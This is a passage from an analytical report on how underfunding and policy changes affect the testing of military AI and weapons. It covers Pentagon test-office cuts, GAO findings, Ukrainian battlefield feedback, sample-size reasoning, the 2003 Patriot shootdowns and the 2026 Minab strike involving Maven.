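Congress could set a legal minimum for the office's staff. The office once had 126 posts for 265 programmes, or one for every 2.1. It now has 45 posts for 173 programmes, or one for every 3.8, and would need about 82 posts to return to the earlier ratio. A minimum is easy to check, but it would not guarantee that the staff understood electronic warfare or machine learning. If Kendall is right about the office's scope, the old ratio may also have been too generous.

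So far Congress has chosen a vaguer rule. The defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the Secretary of Defense to request enough money for the Director to carry out the office's legal duties, according to the Office of Senator Warren. The administration's next request was two-thirds below the office's fiscal 2026 budget. The rule is hard to enforce because it names no amount, and the administration can argue that a smaller office needs less.

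The rank of the office's staff matters as well as their number. Its deputy directors used to have a standing similar to a two-star general's, which helped them in disputes with the services. The reorganisation gave their duties to action officers, on top of their existing jobs. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the deputies should hold senior rank again. Congress had told the office to report within 60 days on how the reorganisation affected its testing work, but the office had not done so by May 2026, according to Military Times.

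### Faster routes with fewer duties

The Pentagon's middle tier of acquisition lets programmes skip many of the usual steps so they can field new equipment sooner. In fiscal 2024 the operational test office received $10.6 million to oversee more of these programmes. By February 2026 its oversight list included only 15 of about 110.

The law requires the Director to approve operational test plans for major programmes, but it does not mention the middle tier. Oversight of middle-tier programmes was therefore an obvious candidate for cuts when Hegseth told the office to give up work that the law did not require. This matters for AI in particular because the National Academies found no modern Air Force AI in major programmes. Rules tied to such programmes may miss much of it, however many staff the office has.

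The other 95 or so programmes may still be tested, since the services have their own test organisations. Action officers told GAO they were concerned that the services could use the middle tier to avoid some operational and live-fire tests. The gap in the law is real, but the officers did not claim that any service had already avoided tests this way.

Hegseth widened the policy in November 2025. According to GAO, a new memorandum required the department to reduce test oversight and simplify test requirements as part of a general effort to deliver weapons faster. In a speech that Military Times quoted, Hegseth accepted more risk in buying weapons in exchange for less risk in operations, reasoning that troops are safer if they get new equipment sooner.

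GAO asked Congress to consider whether the law should explicitly require the office to oversee middle-tier and classified programmes. Another option is to base testing requirements on the harm a system could do. Managers could then not avoid them by choosing a different route, and software that schedules lorry repairs would face lighter requirements than an armed drone. Either change would need more staff. If the office added the 95 missing programmes to the 173 it already oversees and kept 45 civilian posts, each post would cover about six programmes.

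### Budgets built around platforms

Defence budgets mostly pay for quantities of equipment, such as 50 aircraft or 400 vehicles. The services traditionally conduct the main operational test on the first few production models, ahead of a single decision on whether to start full-rate production. This suits a missile whose design will stay much the same for years. But a drone's recognition software may change a month after the decision, when the programme's managers have already spent their test budget.

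GAO compared the Pentagon's test policies with the practices of leading companies, which test and revise a product in continuous cycles. Policies for software and urgent needs included some of these practices, but those for major programmes and the middle tier, which account for most weapons spending, largely did not. This is good evidence that the rules suit products that change slowly. The comparison doesn't measure how many AI updates have gone into service without new tests.

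Governments could budget for retesting as a running cost, as they do for fuel and repairs. If the drone received 12 updates a year for ten years and each update needed a $1 million test, retesting would cost $120 million, more than the $80 million planned for developing the drone. A buyer who saw that figure at the start might accept fewer updates, or pay the developer to isolate the recognition model so testers could check it separately.

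Testers also need access to what the developer has built. GAO wants them to use the contractor's digital twins (virtual copies of a weapon) to check changes between live tests. The army may have to secure that access in the original contract, before it knows which updates will come. Seif and colleagues point out that many academic methods for testing AI do not suit defence programmes, because there one organisation develops the system and another tests it.

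### Ranges and data that every programme needs

Suppose a range with snow and jamming equipment would cost $40 million and save each of 20 programmes $5 million. Together they would save $100 million, so the range would be worth building. But no programme manager would spend $40 million to save $5 million, and each would rather wait for somebody else to pay. Test data, simulations and research on methods have the same funding problem.

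The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, wants the department to fund test facilities that all its parts can use, which fits the incentive for each programme to let others pay. However, the Pentagon does not leave shared facilities entirely to individual programmes. It has a Test Resource Management Center, and for fiscal 2026 it requested more than $1.6 billion in central funding for test technology. The incentive to let others pay explains why central funding is necessary, but not why Congress or the Pentagon would provide too little of it.

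Limited central authority may partly explain the low spending. In a review of critical technologies, GAO found that the Pentagon's research and engineering office had not told the military services how much to invest in each one. The office also had no legal power to certify the services' budgets. GAO favoured giving it that power, which would help it align their spending with the department's priorities. The finding concerns technology in general, so it is only indirect evidence about test ranges.

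The Institute for Defense Analyses managed the operational test office's shared central store of test data under contract. After the 2025 order, work on the contract stopped, and the staff had trouble getting at the data for about two months. GAO has asked Congress to consider whether the department needs a store of its own.

Central funding of test ranges still leaves open how much to charge programmes for using them. If programmes pay the full cost of each day on a range, their managers have a reason to fly fewer trials. If the range is free, more programmes will want to use it than it can take, and someone must decide which go first.

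### Rivalry and the withdrawn reports

Armed forces want rivals and their own legislators to see what they can do. In late 2026 the US Air Force publicised a photograph of an uncrewed General Atomics combat aircraft firing a missile over the Mojave Desert, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026). A hundred flights to measure how often the aircraft's software makes mistakes would attract much less attention. Yet one successful shot is very weak evidence of reliability. By the formula used earlier, a weapon that fails 95 percent of the time still has a 5 percent chance of passing a single trial.

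The example also counts against a simple version of the theory, because a display of capability can be a step in a proper test programme. The shot was part of a phased series of tests, with another event due in December. Rivalry gives governments an incentive to favour visible results, but this case does not show that the Air Force took money from less visible tests.

Rivalry also gives governments a reason to hide weaknesses. On 30 July 2026 the operational test office removed the links to 25 years of its unclassified annual reports. Its director, Amy Henninger, restricted access because foreign adversaries could use AI to exploit the information, according to ForUA's *Міністерство війни США видалило із сайту розсекречені дані про військові випробування* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on Bloomberg's reporting. The worry has some basis, since software could find patterns across thousands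 of pages that a reader of a single report would miss.

But the removal did little to keep the files secret. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), an American watchdog group that has since republished the files, reports that anyone who had their addresses could still find them on the department's website on 17 August (POGO, 2026). POGO argues that the removal appears to break federal law. One statute requires an unclassified version of the annual report that needs no controls on distribution, and another requires the Pentagon to make reports to Congress public.

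On 12 August Warren and Norcross asked Hegseth to restore the reports and to answer 26 questions about the office within two weeks. Terrill was still reporting their demand on 31 August. Congress will continue to receive test findings, but reporters and outside analysts will find them harder to use. If LaPlante is right that publicity makes the services repair faults, managers now have less to fear from a bad result and less reason to pay for the tests that would prevent one. The department could meet much of the security concern by leaving sensitive details out of the public version.

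### Testing as a way to speed adoption

Hegseth's order treated much of the test office's work as a source of delay. Michèle Flournoy, Avril Haines and Gabrielle Chefitz had made nearly the opposite argument in *Building Trust through Testing*, which the consulting firm WestExec Advisors published in October 2020. According to CSET's summary of the report, they argued that commanders will be slow to adopt AI they do not trust, and that a strong test system would speed up deployment by increasing trust.

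Flournoy, a former Under Secretary of Defense, said the Pentagon's established test system did not suit AI. Flournoy, Haines and a third co-author wanted the Pentagon to fund research with industry and universities, set up a body in the Secretary of Defense's office to coordinate testing, and match test requirements to risk. At a CSET event, Flournoy also called for investment in red teams, which attack a system to find its weaknesses, because enemies would try to corrupt its data. Haines acknowledged that the Pentagon would have to meet high standards without stifling innovation.

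Whether testing speeds adoption depends on what is holding adoption back. If commanders hesitate because they lack evidence, a good test may save years. If the factory cannot build enough drones, a longer test will not help and may add delay. A test may also show that a system is bad, in which case slower adoption is the right result. In the surveys, officers reported more trust in more precise systems. This supports one step of the argument, but the surveys did not measure how quickly anyone adopted a system. To find out whether testing speeds adoption, researchers would have to compare similar systems that had received different amounts of testing.

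The timing of tests could explain some of the disagreement. GAO found that the usual late tests help troops understand a weapon's limits but do little to deliver it faster. Early tests can find faults while repairs are still cheap. The Department of Defense accepted this in its 2025 AI guidebook, where it tells developmental testers to examine calibrated trust, among other things, to avoid costly rework.

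The Pentagon has carried out part of the 2020 programme. By 2024 its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) was writing best-practice guidance, developing test tools and assessing programmes. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024) describes guidance meant to get testers with no AI expertise 80 to 90 percent of the way to a solution. But staffing has not kept up with the guidance. The operational test office has lost about half or more of its civilian posts, along with its directorate for emerging technologies, and seven of the Pentagon's ten responsible AI posts were empty in 2026.

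### Outside the United States

The evidence for these causes is American, but several of them should apply elsewhere. Any army that tests at the end of a programme with a fixed budget can lose its test money to an overrun, and officials everywhere have careers to protect. Other causes depend on national law. The middle-tier gap in oversight can arise only in countries that have such a route. A country without an independent test office cannot suffer a cut like the one in 2025, but it may also have nobody able to publish a bad result.

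Small buyers face a further obstacle, because a test costs the same however small the order. If a drone costs $500,000, an army that buys 4,000 of them spends $2 billion, and a $15 million test adds less than 1 percent. A smaller army with $20 million could buy 40 drones without testing, but only ten if it paid for the same test.

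## Whether use in the field can replace testing beforehand

The small army that could buy 40 drones without testing them, or ten with a test, might issue all 40 and learn from what goes wrong. Senior American officials now defend this approach for military AI in general, and Ukraine has revised its drones during a war. The approach can work, but only for systems whose failures users can see, survive and report.

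### The case for fielding first

Toropin's *Hegseth outlines new weapons buying priorities in remarks at National War College* (2025) reports that in November 2025 Hegseth said "an 85% solution in the hands of our armed forces today" was far better than an unreachable perfect one still in testing. His model was the MRAP, a mine-resistant vehicle. Scores of American troops had died from roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan because their vehicles had too little armour. Defense Secretary Robert Gates got the MRAP through the buying process in under a year, and more troops would have died if it had taken longer.

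Hegseth made a similar argument about AI in the strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January. He wrote that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future, "and therefore speed wins". He argued that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment", where alignment usually means how far an AI system does what people intend. The strategy contains no estimate of either risk.

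Hegseth said the department must eliminate "blockers" in areas including test and evaluation, contracting, hiring and data sharing. He said the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. A new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and may waive any requirement not set by statute.

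This power matters more for AI than for most weapons, because much military AI may fall outside the major programmes for which federal law requires operational tests. The department itself sets many of the rules that do cover AI. For example, its manual requires test data that developers have not seen, but the board could apparently waive that requirement.

Supporters of speed argue that weapons don't deter anyone while they are still being tested, and that a year-old test plan doesn't account for how the enemy has changed since. They also point out that a cheap drone can crash without killing a crew, and that soldiers trust equipment they have used. Hegseth wants AI in operators' hands, with feedback "within days not years". GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes Emil Michael, whose research and engineering office runs the board, as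 saying that "speed defines victory in the AI era." Michael thinks the department has deployed too little AI in the past, according to Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*.

Officials do not propose to stop testing. In its November 2025 *Acquisition Transformation Strategy*, the Department of War promises more test equipment, ranges and people, but fewer managers to oversee the tests.

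A rough calculation shows when delaying a system is more dangerous than fielding it untested. Suppose a new system would save ten lives a month, and testing would delay it by six months. There is a one in five chance that the system has a serious fault, which the test would catch. If the army fields it now, there is an 80 percent chance of saving 60 lives during those six months, or 48 on average, and a 20 percent chance of losing lives to the fault until somebody notices. Fielding first is better if the fault would kill fewer than 240 people (48 ÷ 0.2). A fault that kills five people and is discovered within a week is well below that limit. A hidden fault that kills 15 people a month for two years would kill 360, so in that case the army should test first.

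Whether an "85% solution" is acceptable also depends on what is missing. Soldiers can plan around a drone that has 85 percent of its intended range, but if it identifies 85 percent of vehicles correctly, they don't know which identifications are wrong. Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute warned in Toropin's report that if the department excuses contractors from some requirements, they could finish sooner but hand over equipment that fails to do the job the buyer had in mind.

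### Learning from combat in Ukraine

The best evidence for learning in the field comes from Ukraine. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) describes the armed forces as the main source of feedback for drone makers. It counts eight phases in the development of front-line drones between 2022 and 2025, roughly one every six months, as each side found answers to the other's weapons and jamming. GAO found in June 2025 that 79 major American weapons programmes were expected to take an average of about 12 years to deliver a first capability. Testing takes up only part of that time, but a test plan written at the start would be badly out of date by delivery.

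Trent Emeneker, who manages the American drone programme Artemis, described Ukrainian feedback loops as "incredibly fast" in United24 Media's *Ukraine's Guerrilla Drone Warfare Is Spurring a US Military Shift*. A Ukrainian marine commander told the same outlet that some manufacturers had adjusted their drones to the unit's needs.

Ukraine also collects combat results through a points scheme. Units earn points for each Russian soldier they kill or incapacitate and each piece of equipment they destroy. They spend the points on more drones in a government marketplace. Units must back each claim with at least two videos, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The Ukrainian outlet Censor.net reported in *More than 181,000 drones, UGVs, EW systems and other equipment delivered* that about 95 percent of drone units have joined. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence counted 819,737 video-confirmed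 hits in 2025, according to *Army of Drones Bonus program delivers results*. Defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov told Interfax-Ukraine that the country had for the first time obtained "real, verified data from the battlefield" for management decisions.

Those data record hits but not misses. About 820,000 hits could come from 1.64 million attacks, a success rate of 50 percent, or from 4.1 million, a rate of 20 percent. Units also gain no points for submitting a video of a drone striking the wrong people. The marketplace may partly make up for this, because a drone that often fails should lose customers even if nobody has measured its failure rate.

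According to OSW's *Game of drones* (2025), a Polish study, the accuracy of Ukrainian drones rose from 30 percent in 2022 to 70 percent two years later. Combat feedback probably helped, but so may better pilots and parts. OSW also cites an estimate that 60 to 80 percent of strikes by first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera, still fail to destroy their targets. Armour and jamming are the main reasons. (A drone can hit a tank without destroying it, so the two figures are compatible.)

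Even Ukraine has added checks before use. Its drone forces operate more than 250 models of uneven quality, and in December 2024 the government began requiring technical certificates and an expert assessment of each model. OSW reports that these rules slowed deliveries and exposed purchasing to corruption, because suppliers could not sell without the documents. Badly run checks can therefore leave front-line units short of drones, as supporters of speed fear. In June 2025 the defence ministry opened a platform that lets brigades in key sectors order directly from selected suppliers.

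Most of this experience concerns drones that people fly. Kostiuk and colleagues find that AI in Ukraine mainly speeds up analysis, navigation and target tracking, while people keep control of lethal decisions. A pilot watching the drone's video can notice many of the software's mistakes. An army that replaced the pilot with software would lose much of that feedback.

### Failures that users can learn from

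Users learn most from failures that they can see, happen often enough to show a pattern, do little harm, and are reported to someone who can fix the fault. Three kinds of system differ in how well their failures meet these conditions.

| | Expendable reconnaissance drone | Air-defence system near friendly aircraft | Targeting aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are failures visible? | Crashes and lost signals are, missed targets often are not | Yes, at once | Often not |
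| Are they frequent? | Yes | No, if the system is any good | Perhaps, but nobody may know |
| Are they cheap? | Usually | No | Not when a strike follows |
| Are they reported? | Yes, if crews and makers talk | Yes, though details may stay secret | Only those that somebody discovers |

Under the rule of three, a force that relies on use in the field needs about 3/p uses without a failure to rule out a failure rate of p. If the system did fail at that rate, the same number of uses would include three failures on average. A Ukrainian brigade uses several hundred first-person-view drones a month, so it can tolerate losing three, but no air force could treat the loss of three fighters the same way.

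When jamming cuts off a reconnaissance drone, its pilot loses the picture immediately. Suppose a brigade randomly assigns its drones one of two radios, flies 100 missions with each, and loses 50 drones with the old radio and 30 with the new one. If the radios were equally good, a difference this large would arise by chance less than one time in 100. The brigade could learn within weeks which radio works better against the jamming the enemy is using now.

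The army would learn much less about the drone's recognition software from using it in combat. In the winter exercise, the army knew that the drone had missed 40 of 100 vehicles because it knew where they all were. In combat, the crew would see the drone's 90 reports but might not learn of a missed vehicle until that vehicle opened fire. Even if the drone is cheap, soldiers could die if a platoon drives down a road that the drone has reported as empty.

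Mistakes by air-defence forces are far more visible. On 2 March 2026, during the war against Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters by mistake. All six crew members survived. People familiar with the matter suspected that at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter was responsible, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. If they are right, the error was human, but an automated system could make the same mistake with the same losses.

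Users of an automated air-defence system would need to see about 30,000 friendly aircraft in a row pass safely to show with 95 percent confidence that it fires on fewer than one in 10,000. A system that did fire on one in 10,000 would have a 95 percent chance of firing on at least one friendly aircraft during those passes. On a range, testers can fly friendly aircraft past the sensors with the missiles disconnected, so a wrong decision harms nobody.

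A targeting aid can make mistakes that nobody discovers. GAO describes Maven, a flagship Pentagon project, as software that detects and identifies objects in images and video and directs analysts to unusual activity. If such software overlooks a missile launcher, analysts may never examine the image. If it labels a civilian lorry as military, a strike on the lorry may destroy the evidence of the mistake.

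Checking afterwards is also laborious. The detector described earlier examined 10,000 objects and missed five of the 100 targets. An officer who rechecked a random 1,000 of the 9,410 objects that raised no alert would have a 57 percent chance of finding none of those five. Testers can place the targets themselves before deployment, so they can count every miss.

The January strategy may make hidden errors last longer. Hegseth told officials to base future funding for AI systems mainly on how much people use them and on their effect on missions. Analysts may use a fast targeting aid heavily because they have never seen its mistakes.

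### The moral duty to test first

Davidovic and Regan argue in *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* that states have a moral duty to test such weapons rigorously before deploying them. They apply the just war tradition, which concerns when and how states may fight, to how states prepare for war.

Davidovic and Regan argue that a state may keep armed forces because they protect people's basic rights, but that it must prepare in ways that minimise the risk of going to war unjustly or fighting unjustly. AI in weapons increases both risks because it tends to be brittle, meaning that it fails outside familiar conditions, and opaque, meaning that operators may not understand its recommendations. In a crisis, for example, a brittle system may misread an opponent's intentions, and the opponent may mistake a software error for a deliberate attack. Davidovic and Regan conclude that a state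 must test these weapons and review their legality before using them, and they apply the same requirement to software that only advises people on targets.

They also argue that a state must avoid alarming its rivals, who might otherwise rush out untested weapons. They warn against public talk of an "AI arms race", a phrase that Hegseth's strategy uses. They do not show that such language has led any state to skip tests, and rivals presumably watch what a state buys at least as closely as what it says.

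Brittleness varies by system and task, so the premise about brittleness supports more testing for some weapons than for others. The premise about opacity is stronger. If people cannot understand how a system reaches its answers, they have to judge it by its behaviour, and they need tests to observe that behaviour safely.

The argument is weakest on the harm that delay can cause. If armed forces are justified because they protect people, a state under invasion may also fail its people by holding back a useful weapon. Davidovic and Regan partly allow for this. They accept some risk of failure, favour gradual deployment and want testers to compare each weapon with the alternatives, including a human. By that standard, a state could justify fielding an imperfect reconnaissance drone if it would otherwise have to send soldiers to scout on foot.

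Who bears the risk also matters. Hegseth accepted more risk in buying weapons for the promised benefit of less risk to troops in operations. A civilian in a lorry that the software mislabels gets no such benefit and has no say in the decision. The duty to test first is therefore stronger for a targeting aid than for a drone that only watches a road for its own unit.

### Testers early, weapons in stages

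Armed forces can do some testing before they field a system and continue testing once it is in use. The Defense Science Board (2024), which advises the Pentagon, recommended continuous testing, including during training and operations.

The head of the US Army's test command and a senior colleague admit in *ATEC Continuous Evaluation Campaign* that testing "costs too much and takes too long" (Gaydon and Barrett, 2026). The command now gathers data during exercises that units have already planned. It gives first results within seven days of an operational test and publishes a full evaluation within 60 days.

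Gaydon and Barrett's main example is an air-defence vehicle, the SGT STOUT. The Army identified the need for it in 2018 and began developmental testing in 2020. Four units received early versions in 2022, and testers watched them use the vehicle in exercises in 2024. Gaydon and Barrett report that initial fielding took four years, instead of the seven to 15 it would once have taken. However, the Army did not plan to decide on full-rate production until fiscal 2026, eight years after it identified the need. Gaydon and Barrett do not report how many faults the new approach found or missed, so the example is better evidence of the approach's speed than of its thoroughness.

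Even this schedule is too slow for the AI strategy, in which Hegseth called for the latest commercial models to be in service within 30 days of public release. If the Army began testing a model on the day of its release, the full evaluation could still arrive a month after soldiers had started using it.

In *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma*, Schmidt and Guertin (2025), both former directors of the operational test office, also support learning in the field. They would let front-line units act as "living testbeds", as long as the learning is always "controlled and reversible". Like Flournoy and Haines, they warn that cutting tests can slow adoption.

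For the air-defence system, a controlled start could mean connecting it to live sensors without letting it fire. Crews would record every friendly aircraft it would have attacked. After 30,000 passes without such an error, the army could let it recommend shots for a person to approve, and later let it fire by itself in areas closed to friendly aircraft. The army would also have to keep the older system, and crews who could operate it, so that each step could be reversed. Davidovic and Regan cite a similar idea from Wojton and colleagues (2021), who compare such systems to trainee doctors gradually taking on riskier work without supervision.

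A targeting aid would need a different first stage. Analysts could label a random sample of images without seeing the software's answers, and officers could then check both sets of answers against other evidence, such as data from a second sensor. The sample would have to include images for which the software raised no alert, or the check would reveal false alarms but no missed targets.

For the drone, the army could collect the 299 missions it needs from ten platoons flying about 30 each. The platoons should be on different stretches of the front, so that they don't all face the same weather and jammers.

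Staged fielding requires someone to record every use, including the uneventful ones, and someone with the power to stop the next stage. Ukraine's points scheme shows how easily a large dataset can leave out failures. Users may also come to depend on a system during its trial, which makes the system harder to withdraw if the results are poor.

### Delays that more money would not cure

GAO's December 2025 review of the Pentagon's testing policies suggests that testing is slow partly because of how the department organises it. GAO compared the policies with four practices of leading companies, which involve testers early, test in repeated rounds, give testers digital twins and linked design data, and collect users' opinions throughout.

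Officials in nearly half of the eight weapons programmes GAO examined said they had not consulted testers when writing the acquisition strategy, the plan for developing and buying the weapon. Air Force testers said getting data and models from a contractor had sometimes taken an extra year of negotiation. Officials at the Air Force Test Center said testers had historically held back their findings until the final report was signed, which delayed repairs. A larger test budget would not have shortened these delays. However, eight programmes are too few to show how common the problems are, and companies that make commercial products do not have to test them against an enemy.

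In 12 of its 13 recommendations, GAO asks the department as a whole and the Army, Navy and Air Force to write these practices into their test policies. The 13th would add the testers' early role to the department's rules on buying weapons.

The Army and Air Force accepted the recommendations made to them, and the department accepted the 13th. The department only partly accepted the three for its central test offices, mainly because it saw no need to add testing practices to its policies on systems engineering and digital engineering. It also said, in response to the first of the three, that test policy had no authority to require testers' advice on acquisition strategies. The Navy partly accepted two of the recommendations made to it and rejected the one on agreements for continuing feedback from users, because it believes its policy already involves fleet operators.

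The Pentagon and the Navy also complained that GAO had unfairly blamed testing for delays. GAO replied that it had not intended to, and clarified that delays have several causes, including technical problems that programmes discover late. This matters for the argument about speed, because cancelling a late test that would have revealed a design fault would remove the delay but leave the fault.

Some of GAO's remedies cost money. Air Force and Navy officials said poorly funded programmes struggle to pay for digital tools, and testers depend on those programmes for funds. The Pentagon asked GAO to estimate the costs and savings of its recommendations, but GAO replied that the department needed to weigh the costs itself. Better organisation could shorten the waits between trials, but an army would still have to pay for the trials.

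## What too little testing does to trust

When an army doesn't pay for enough trials, its soldiers still have to decide whether to act on a machine's output. Critics of low test spending expect those decisions to get worse, because fewer trials leave a wider range of plausible failure rates. Instructors and the officers who write procedures then can't say when the system is likely to fail, so soldiers would rely on things like rumour, the supplier's marketing, a senior officer's enthusiasm or the most recent failure.

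Suppose 18 of the drone's 20 alerts in a short test are correct. Testers can then be 95 percent confident only that the true share is between about 68 and 99 percent. If 270 of 300 alerts are correct in a longer test, the range narrows to between about 86 and 93 percent. Only the longer test gives a commander who needs alerts to be right at least 80 percent of the time enough evidence to act on them.

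The later steps depend on what people do, so too little testing misleads soldiers only when somebody replaces the missing evidence with unfounded confidence or doubt. An instructor with results from only 20 trials could instead honestly teach soldiers that nobody knows how good the drone is and that they should check every alert.

### Why the error can run either way

Suppose ten companies use a drone whose alerts are right 90 percent of the time. Five have seen a polished demonstration and believe the figure is 98 percent. The other five have heard about a crash and believe it is 82 percent. The average belief is correct, but every company is wrong by eight percentage points. The first five will act on alerts they should ignore if a strike requires 95 percent accuracy, and the other five will ignore alerts they should act on if a less serious decision requires 85 percent.

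A survey of average trust would show no problem in these companies. Too little testing should therefore widen the gap between what people believe about the system and how it performs, without necessarily changing their average trust. A rise or fall in average trust is weak evidence of whether testing is adequate.

Early experience can widen the differences in how much units trust a system. If the system is right 97 percent of the time, about 26 percent of units will see at least one error in their first ten alerts. A unit that stops using the system after an early error gathers no more evidence that could change its mind. Units that trust the system too much will probably see an error eventually because they keep using it, but that error may be serious.

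People also rely on reputation when evidence is missing. In *Trusted autonomous systems in defence*, a review of British policy, Krause (2021) notes that trust in a system depends partly on trust in its owner and inventor. But a company may have earned its reputation with a different product or in easier conditions.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives an unusually full account of how the Army came to trust Patriot too much. Hawley is an Army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s and later led the Army's efforts to make the system's operators more vigilant.

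Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. The software for the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and misidentification is more likely. Studies that Hawley worked on before the Army fielded Patriot in 1984 suggested that the automatic mode was unsuitable against ordinary aircraft, and the first guidance to crews was not to use it.

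In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews used the system's automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrived too fast for people to manage each shot. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but the Army was impressed with Patriot. It then staffed the system with less experienced crews and gave them less training. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning about the automatic mode, but it had no effect. By 2003 the Army held that crews should trust the system without question, and their training consisted largely of rote drills.

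Patriot classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the rules let Patriot's crew fire in self-defence. Both men on board the Tornado died. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the Royal Air Force's inquiry found several causes, including Patriot's classification of targets, the rules for firing, the batteries' autonomous operation and the Tornado's failure to broadcast the signal that would have identified it as friendly.

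The second shootdown is a less clear-cut case of overtrust. Commanders were warier after the first and kept their launchers on standby so they could take a second look before firing. Radar interference then produced a false missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so a launcher fired as soon as it was ready, and the missile's seeker found the F-18. Hawley thinks the officer either didn't know about the mode or forgot it under pressure. An Army board recommended a reprimand, which Hawley considered unjust because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

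The general in charge of Army air defence complained of "unwarranted trust in automation" among Patriot crews, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*. He asked the Army Research Laboratory to investigate, and its team spent much of 2004 reading documents, interviewing people and watching crews train.

This is strong evidence that poor guidance and training can cause overtrust, but weak evidence that too little testing was the cause. The Army had early studies, reports of near misses and, after 1991, operational tests in which similar incidents occurred, but it didn't act on them. It might have ignored the results of more trials too.

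Money and timing may still have mattered. Hawley writes that programmes leave most of their serious evaluation until development is nearly complete, when they rarely have the time or funds to redesign a system and test it again. After 2003 the Army added incidents like the shootdowns to its training and taught crews to question Patriot's output. But similar mistakes occurred in operational tests as late as 2017, particularly when events did not follow the script.

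### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit a girls' primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. They killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), though other counts differ slightly. American officials have told several news organisations that the missiles were American. The Pentagon had not published the findings of its inquiry by 26 November, so accounts of the cause come mainly from unnamed officials.

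American forces were using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources and can suggest targets. With its help they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) reports that satellite images had shown new walls, separate entrances and a playground for years, and that some analysts had noticed them, but nobody updated the main targeting database.

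Chennamkulath was summarising a Bloomberg investigation from September, whose sources included officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. They described a series of preventable failures, including over-reliance on AI, according to Torpey's *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (2026). Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that the inquiry found that outdated intelligence and AI-assisted targeting both contributed to the strike.

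An earlier account, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), blamed people. Former military officials and others familiar with the bombing told Albergotti in March that the compound was probably on a target list that analysts had built over decades. On this account, human reviewers missed changes that image-comparison software, or even an internet search, might have caught.

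These accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. People let the database entry go out of date, the software may have passed it on as a recommendation, and other people may have approved it with too little checking. The officials could be right about over-reliance even if the software worked as designed, because over-reliance is an error by users.

Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems largely performed as programmed, which amounts to saying that the software passed verification. Validation would have to cover the whole process, including the database and the people who approve the targets, and a process that leads to a school being targeted has failed validation.

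The best-known test figures for Maven measure how well it identifies objects. Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 showed that Maven was correct about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent of the time in conditions such as bad weather, while human analysts were correct 84 percent of the time. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites these figures in connection with Minab, but they don't measure whether database entries are correct. Software could recognise every building in an image and still pass on an entry that wrongly calls one of them a barracks.

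An army could test for that mistake directly by planting outdated entries in a practice target list and counting how many the staff and software caught. If they caught 59 in a row, the testers could be 95 percent confident that the process missed fewer than 5 percent of outdated entries. Even a miss rate near 5 percent might be too high for a large campaign. The United States struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war, according to White House figures cited in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. If 1 percent of the entries for those targets had been out of date, a process that missed 5 percent of the outdated ones would have let six or seven through.

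Such a test needs no range or missiles, so if nobody ran one before the war, a lack of money probably wasn't the reason. The Pentagon's unpublished report may show what testers had examined and what the staff knew about Maven's limits. Without those facts, Minab is a plausible case of overtrust, but nobody has established a link to underfunded testing.

Other explanations fit. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators had very little time to review each target. Lawfare cites a Pentagon programme, begun in 2022, that hired about 166 people to reduce civilian harm, and calls the strike just the kind of mistake the United States had been working to prevent. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, thinks the greatest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards, whether a person or a machine made the decision.

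### Systems that people restrict or refuse

After the second shootdown, trust in Patriot swung the other way. The Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, withdrew the batteries' authority to fire even in self-defence. Crews needed specific permission for each shot, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask. Hawley writes that this effectively took Patriot out of the fight. No more ballistic missiles came, so the restriction did no harm, but similar limits were still in force in 2017.

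It is hard to say whether this was undertrust. Hawley counts 11 engagements in what he calls the ballistic-missile role, two of which hit friendly aircraft. That is an error rate of 18 percent, but with so few engagements the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 2 to 52 percent. The Air Force had good reason to be careful, but almost no basis for deciding how careful. Hawley warns that very close human control is also dangerous, because a large missile attack could overwhelm operators who won't let the system work.

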